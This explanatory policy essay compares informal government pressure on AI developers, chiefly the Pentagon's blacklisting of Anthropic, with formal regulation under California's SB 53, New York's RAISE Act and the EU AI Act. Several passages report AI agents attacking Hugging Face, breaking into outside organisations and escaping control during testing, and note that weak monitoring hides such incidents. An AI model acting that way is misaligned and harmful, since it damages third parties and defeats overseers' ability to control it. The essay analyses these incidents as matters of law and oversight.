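The government's dependence became clearer in April 2026, when senior White House officials discussed Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, with Amodei only seven weeks after the blacklisting. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos at about that time, even though it is part of the Department of War, which was still excluding Anthropic as a security risk under section 4713.

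This makes sense if the government depends on some products more than others. The department could move ordinary work from Claude to another company's model within months. A model that finds dangerous flaws in software before an enemy does is much harder to replace, at least until a rival releases one as good. Officials who gave it up to punish its maker would leave their own networks less secure.

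Despite the talks, the government did not withdraw the remaining designation. It kept defending the exclusion in court and won in September. The government's dependence on Anthropic gave the company access to officials, but did not settle the contract dispute in its favor. Officials could keep using the company's most valuable product and still punish it elsewhere.

This kind of leverage also fades quickly, because a developer whose best model is six months ahead of its rivals has about six months to use that advantage. Being indispensable can even lead to more government control, since officials have a stronger reason to compel supply or restrict foreign access when a model is unusually powerful. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act because he wanted Claude, and in June the government ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals.

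The law firms had little leverage of this sort, because the government employs thousands of lawyers and did not need any one firm.

### Did other AI companies become more cautious?

The best-documented change is among defence contractors, many of which looked for ways to stop using Claude in government work. They were cautious about whom they bought from, but that is little evidence of whether they, or other developers, became less willing to disagree with officials.

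Within two weeks of Anthropic's blacklisting, some of its competitors had filed briefs supporting its lawsuit (Miller and Whitford, 2026, *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry*). AI companies buy from, sell to and invest in one another, so a measure against one can hurt the rest. These competitors were protecting their own interests, but they would have done so more quietly if they had been thoroughly frightened. When Trump attacked Perkins Coie, none of the largest law firms supported it as openly, although more than 500 smaller and mid-sized firms signed a brief on its behalf.

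Other evidence of caution is harder to interpret. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, delayed GPT-5.6 when the administration asked, and discussed giving the government a stake. It might have done so because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it also wanted the contract, had its own reasons to test a powerful model before release, and had been talking to officials about public ownership before Anthropic was blacklisted.

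The broader claim that punishing Anthropic silenced people across the industry comes mainly from those who feared it would. FIRE et al. argued in June 2026 that the designation would deter others from speaking and signaled to businesses that they would be wise to keep away from Anthropic. The groups behind the brief range from the libertarian Cato Institute to a progressive technology coalition, so the concern is not limited to one political camp. But they were making a prediction to support one side in a lawsuit. Their lawyers came from Perkins Coie, which was evidently still willing to oppose the administration in court a year after the order against it.

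Law firms also advised AI companies to prepare for similar treatment. Manes (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Supply Chain' Designation*, told them to treat the dispute as a warning and to review their contracts, internal rules and plans for responding to government demands. Following this advice might make companies more cautious about such demands or better at refusing them. Law firms have a reason to stress the danger because they sell this advice.

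Developers might plausibly share less with outside testers such as METR now that the FTC's investigation covers it, but this has not been observed either.

Silence is difficult to measure because companies seldom announce that they have decided not to criticise the government. Researchers could adapt the approach Reuters used when it reviewed law firms' websites and court cases, by comparing AI developers' usage policies, safety reports and public comments on military AI from before and after 27 February 2026. If companies with large federal contracts had removed more restrictions or spoken less than companies without such contracts, that would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than anything in the court briefs.

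## How does this pressure compare with formal regulation?

Officials can clearly act faster through pressure than through general rules. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its contract terms. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law in June 2025 that developers do not have to obey until January 2027. It is less clear whether pressure or rules change a developer's conduct more, or for longer.

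Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The main binding rules come from California, New York and the European Union.

### What the rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the country's first frontier AI safety law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. SB 53 covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

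These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

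Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be, so the more a developer promises, the more legal risk it takes on.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was harder to pass. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed their amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

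A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules under the Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can also accept federal standards for incident reports in place of the state's own, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. Maria Vullo ran the department when, according to the NRA, she pressed insurers to stop dealing with gun groups. The department will soon have formal power over AI developers, and it also supervises some of the banks and insurers they may use.

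The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how they built these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm.

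The EU amended the Act just before that date, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). They delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties for general-purpose models. They also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

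| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | All makers, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | The AI Office |
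| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Yes, in extreme cases |

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

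The Commission also made a public threat. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" their models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face in July. This warning was informal pressure, but unlike Hegseth's boycott, it described a power that officials had.

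The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations. It had already judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. If it does not, the EU's rules are weakest at a stage when developers may have switched off some of a model's safeguards.

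The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. As of early December, the office had not announced a fine against a frontier developer.

California's first big case over a frontier model's behaviour relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, while continuing to monitor the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents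 attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI is right that other labs, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. But the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a prosecutor may reasonably start with what looks like the worst case.

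The heading of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 mostly punishes developers for failing to publish, report or keep their own promises. It does not directly prohibit a developer from testing a dangerous model in a badly secured environment. The older laws may also allow far larger penalties. The maximum under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of people a company misled, so the maximum for misleading a million people could be $2.5 billion.

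The older laws give developers much less guidance, however. OpenAI could not have learned from a ban on public nuisances how to secure a test environment. A court will not decide what the law required until after the attack.

### What the maximum fines would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Dividing a penalty by that rate gives the time the company needed to earn it:

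$1 million ÷ ($16.8 billion ÷ 92 days) ≈ 8 minutes.

The EU AI Act bases its maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year, so the maximum in 2027 will depend on Anthropic's revenue in 2026. That revenue was about $33.1 billion in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the total for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine will be about $1.5 billion.

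| Measure | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | Up to $1 million | 8 minutes |
| A repeat violation of the RAISE Act | Up to $3 million | 24 minutes |
| One violation lasting a year, under a pending US Senate bill | Up to $91 million | 12 hours |
| Loss of the Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | 26 hours |
| EU fine, based on 2026 revenue | Up to $1.5 billion | 8 days |
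| Customers avoiding Anthropic after the blacklisting | $3 billion, if that is what Rao meant by "several billion" | 16 days |

The last figure is an untested forecast. The fines are maximums for one violation, and a state could find many. But California would have to prove about 183 separate violations for the fines to equal one day's revenue.

Small fines are a problem if a developer has a lot to gain from cutting corners. Suppose, hypothetically, that shortening a safety test lets Anthropic release a model a week early and raises that week's revenue by 5 per cent, or about $64 million. A company that cared only about money would still run the full test if

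q × F > $64 million,

where F is the fine and q is the chance of having to pay it. A $1 million fine could not change the decision even if it were certain. A $1.5 billion EU fine could, as long as the company saw more than about a 4 per cent chance of paying it.

In practice, executives consider more than the fine. A court finding that a developer broke its own safety framework would help anyone else suing it, and might worry customers who chose it for its caution. The AI Office could also do much more damage by restricting a model than by fining its maker. Still, most of the American penalties would do little to frighten a frontier developer.

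### Where each is stronger

| | Formal regulation | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and could enforce the duties for general-purpose models only in August 2026 | Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude three days after Hegseth's ultimatum |
| Size of the cost | From $1 million per violation in California to 3% of annual revenue in the EU | Perhaps several billion dollars, if frightened customers leave |
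| Precision of the demand | California sets a deadline of 15 days or 24 hours for incident reports | Hegseth's boycott covered "any commercial activity" and had no basis in statute |
| Predictability | Each law states its maximum fine | The same administration punished Anthropic for restricting Claude and then restricted its newest models |
| Coverage | More than 30 companies received the EU's requests | The designations named one developer |
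| Openness to review | California must win in court before it collects a penalty | Anthropic lost business before any judge had ruled |
| Change of government | Repeal needs a vote | US bank regulators went from discouraging crypto business to opposing debanking |

Pressure can take almost as long as legislation. Delaware and California needed about ten months to agree on the safety conditions for OpenAI's restructuring because they wanted detailed commitments, while California took about a year to replace the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. Officials can threaten a company quickly, but they need longer to work out what it should do instead.

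Regulation is also less precise than the table suggests. SB 53 sets exact deadlines but lets developers decide the harder question of how much risk is acceptable. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" was fairly clear by comparison, though the punishment confused contractors.

Because AI developers compete, it matters how many of them a rule or demand covers. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took the business within hours. A rule that binds every developer removes the reward for giving in when a rival refuses. A company can also more easily accept a safety measure that slows it down if its rivals have to adopt it too.

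Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove a case before the developer pays a penalty, but a company facing a boycott loses customers first and sues afterwards, so any delay in the case costs it money.

A change of government can also threaten statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal SB 53, but a court or Congress could override the law. Only California's attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, so one who disliked it could choose not to enforce it.

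Giving officials formal powers can also make their informal pressure stronger, as it does for bank examiners. An AI developer that needed a government licence for each new model would have good reason to listen to officials' requests about other matters. A law can reduce this danger by setting deadlines and requiring written reasons, but probably can't remove it.

### What developers changed

It is hard to find anything that developers do differently because of SB 53 alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, two years before California required one. The law's main effect on them is probably to stop them from abandoning a framework quietly, since a large developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's requests may have more effect, because the AI Office has told OpenAI and Anthropic that what they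 had chosen to disclose was not enough.

Pressure has produced clearer changes, some of which tightened safety practice. OpenAI accepted a committee with the power to stop a release as a condition of its restructuring, and it delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to police themselves. The accord's effect is harder to determine. It called for outside evaluators inside the companies, but Anthropic had already committed to that on its own.

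Other pressure loosened the limits on AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use while the Pentagon was pressing it to drop them all, and officials punished it for keeping the last two. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove safeguards, unlike the two states, which were asking another developer to add them, though looser limits on military use are not necessarily unsafe.

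Developers also change their conduct for reasons unrelated to governments. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). No law required the delay, and the company said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says competition for staff also influences developers. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he thinks makes those companies more interested in the practice.

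People who want developers to be more careful cannot rely on a president's ability to delay a risky model with a phone call, because the next president could use the same influence to hurry a model out or have its refusals removed. In 2026, a single administration pushed in both directions. The uncertainty also affects people who want fewer restrictions. A friendly administration can leave developers alone, but it cannot promise that the next one will, and companies have to plan data centres and models years ahead.

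### The argument for threats

The legal scholar Tim Wu made the best-known case for informal threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that how well a regulatory tool works depends on how settled the industry is. When a technology or business model is new and the facts keep changing, an agency may base a binding rule on a bad guess and then struggle to correct it. A public warning lets the agency influence companies while it learns, and the agency can easily drop the warning if it turns out to be wrong. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries, where officials know enough to write a rule.

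AI fits this description about as well as any industry. In June, Amodei (2026) complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could change completely in the years Congress might take to pass a law. New York rewrote its definition of a large developer before the RAISE Act took effect. The uncertainty over escaped models in Europe is also the sort of mistake Wu would expect, because product regulators naturally focus on when a company starts selling a product.

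But Wu's argument supports only some kinds of threat. On 11 September, the Commission publicly warned a whole industry about a danger that officials were still trying to understand. The boycott of Anthropic, however, had little to do with uncertainty about technology, because Hegseth knew exactly which contract term he wanted. The Pentagon also already had plenty of flexibility as a customer.

Derek Bambauer, another legal scholar, argued against this kind of pressure in *Against Jawboning* (2015), which is mostly about officials pressing internet companies to remove material that the government could not have banned. His main objection is that officials who make threats at or beyond the edge of their authority avoid the constitutional limits on lawmaking. Nobody votes on the policy, the public may never hear of it, and a company that gives in has no reason to challenge it in court. An internet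 company has little to gain by defending one user's post, much as a bank has little to gain by defending a gun dealer's account.

Bambauer sorted government pressure by how strongly officials compel a company and whether they have the authority to. This is more useful than sorting it by whether it is formal. The state attorneys general had clear authority over OpenAI's charitable assets and published the terms they obtained, but Hegseth had no authority for a boycott. A strict ban on informal requests would also prevent some useful ones, such as asking a developer to wait a few weeks while officials check a model that could help hackers.

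Others defend informal tools because there is not yet a law. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, plainly worried officials, but they could have done very little about it if they had waited for a statute. SB 53 does not directly forbid what OpenAI is accused of doing, the AI Act may not cover it, and Congress has passed nothing. However, a temporary arrangement could become permanent. The September accord may have made legislation seem less urgent, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

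### Does pressure make developers hide their problems?

A developer that reviews its accidents honestly can give officials material for a case, as OpenAI found in Florida. The AI Office also asked for more information after reading what companies had volunteered. A cautious lawyer might therefore decide it is safer to write down less.

Mandatory reporting should reduce the embarrassment of admitting an accident. If ten developers have accidents and only one admits it, that one looks careless, but if all ten must report, customers and officials can see that accidents are common. California also limits the embarrassment by anonymising what it publishes. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

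SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors less carefully will discover fewer incidents, and according to the state, OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for days. Whistleblower protection helps only if someone inside the company knows what happened. Requiring developers to monitor tests, or to let outsiders watch them, would address this problem more directly than reporting deadlines do.

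Investigations also may not have made developers more secretive. Anthropic described its models' escapes in its prospectus while the FTC was investigating the company. Securities law gave it a strong reason to do so, which is another example of a general rule leading a company to disclose something it might have preferred to keep quiet.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

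- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable model from immediately helping to build the next one.
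- The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen report a suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days. As described, it would slow research, but the company could still sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days.

The power to block training would be much stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic would give the government this power despite their court fight, but Amodei wants officials to use it only through "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Anthropic had seen what can happen without such a process when the Pentagon blacklisted it. A developer might well prefer a more powerful government if officials had to give notice and reasons for their decisions.

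Amodei also argued that voluntary restraint is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon supports this.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He wrote that it imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. A hypothetical example partly supports him. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up earning $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

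A law can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. California and New York both apply their main duties only to developers that earn more than $500 million, and Amodei's proposal is about frontier models, not small ones adapted for a single business. However, VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Raising the threshold protects start-ups but leaves more of those models uncovered.

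Sacks also has some reason to suspect Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related criticism of Amodei's September proposal. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. The November plan partly answers his criticism, since it would put the limits in law and let the government enforce them. But a limit on the speed of progress would still benefit a company that is already ahead if it made it harder for others to catch up.

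AI executives may not be the best people to persuade Congress. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with them and that they were becoming a political liability. A bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic had not passed by mid-November. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

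Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would need many Republican votes.
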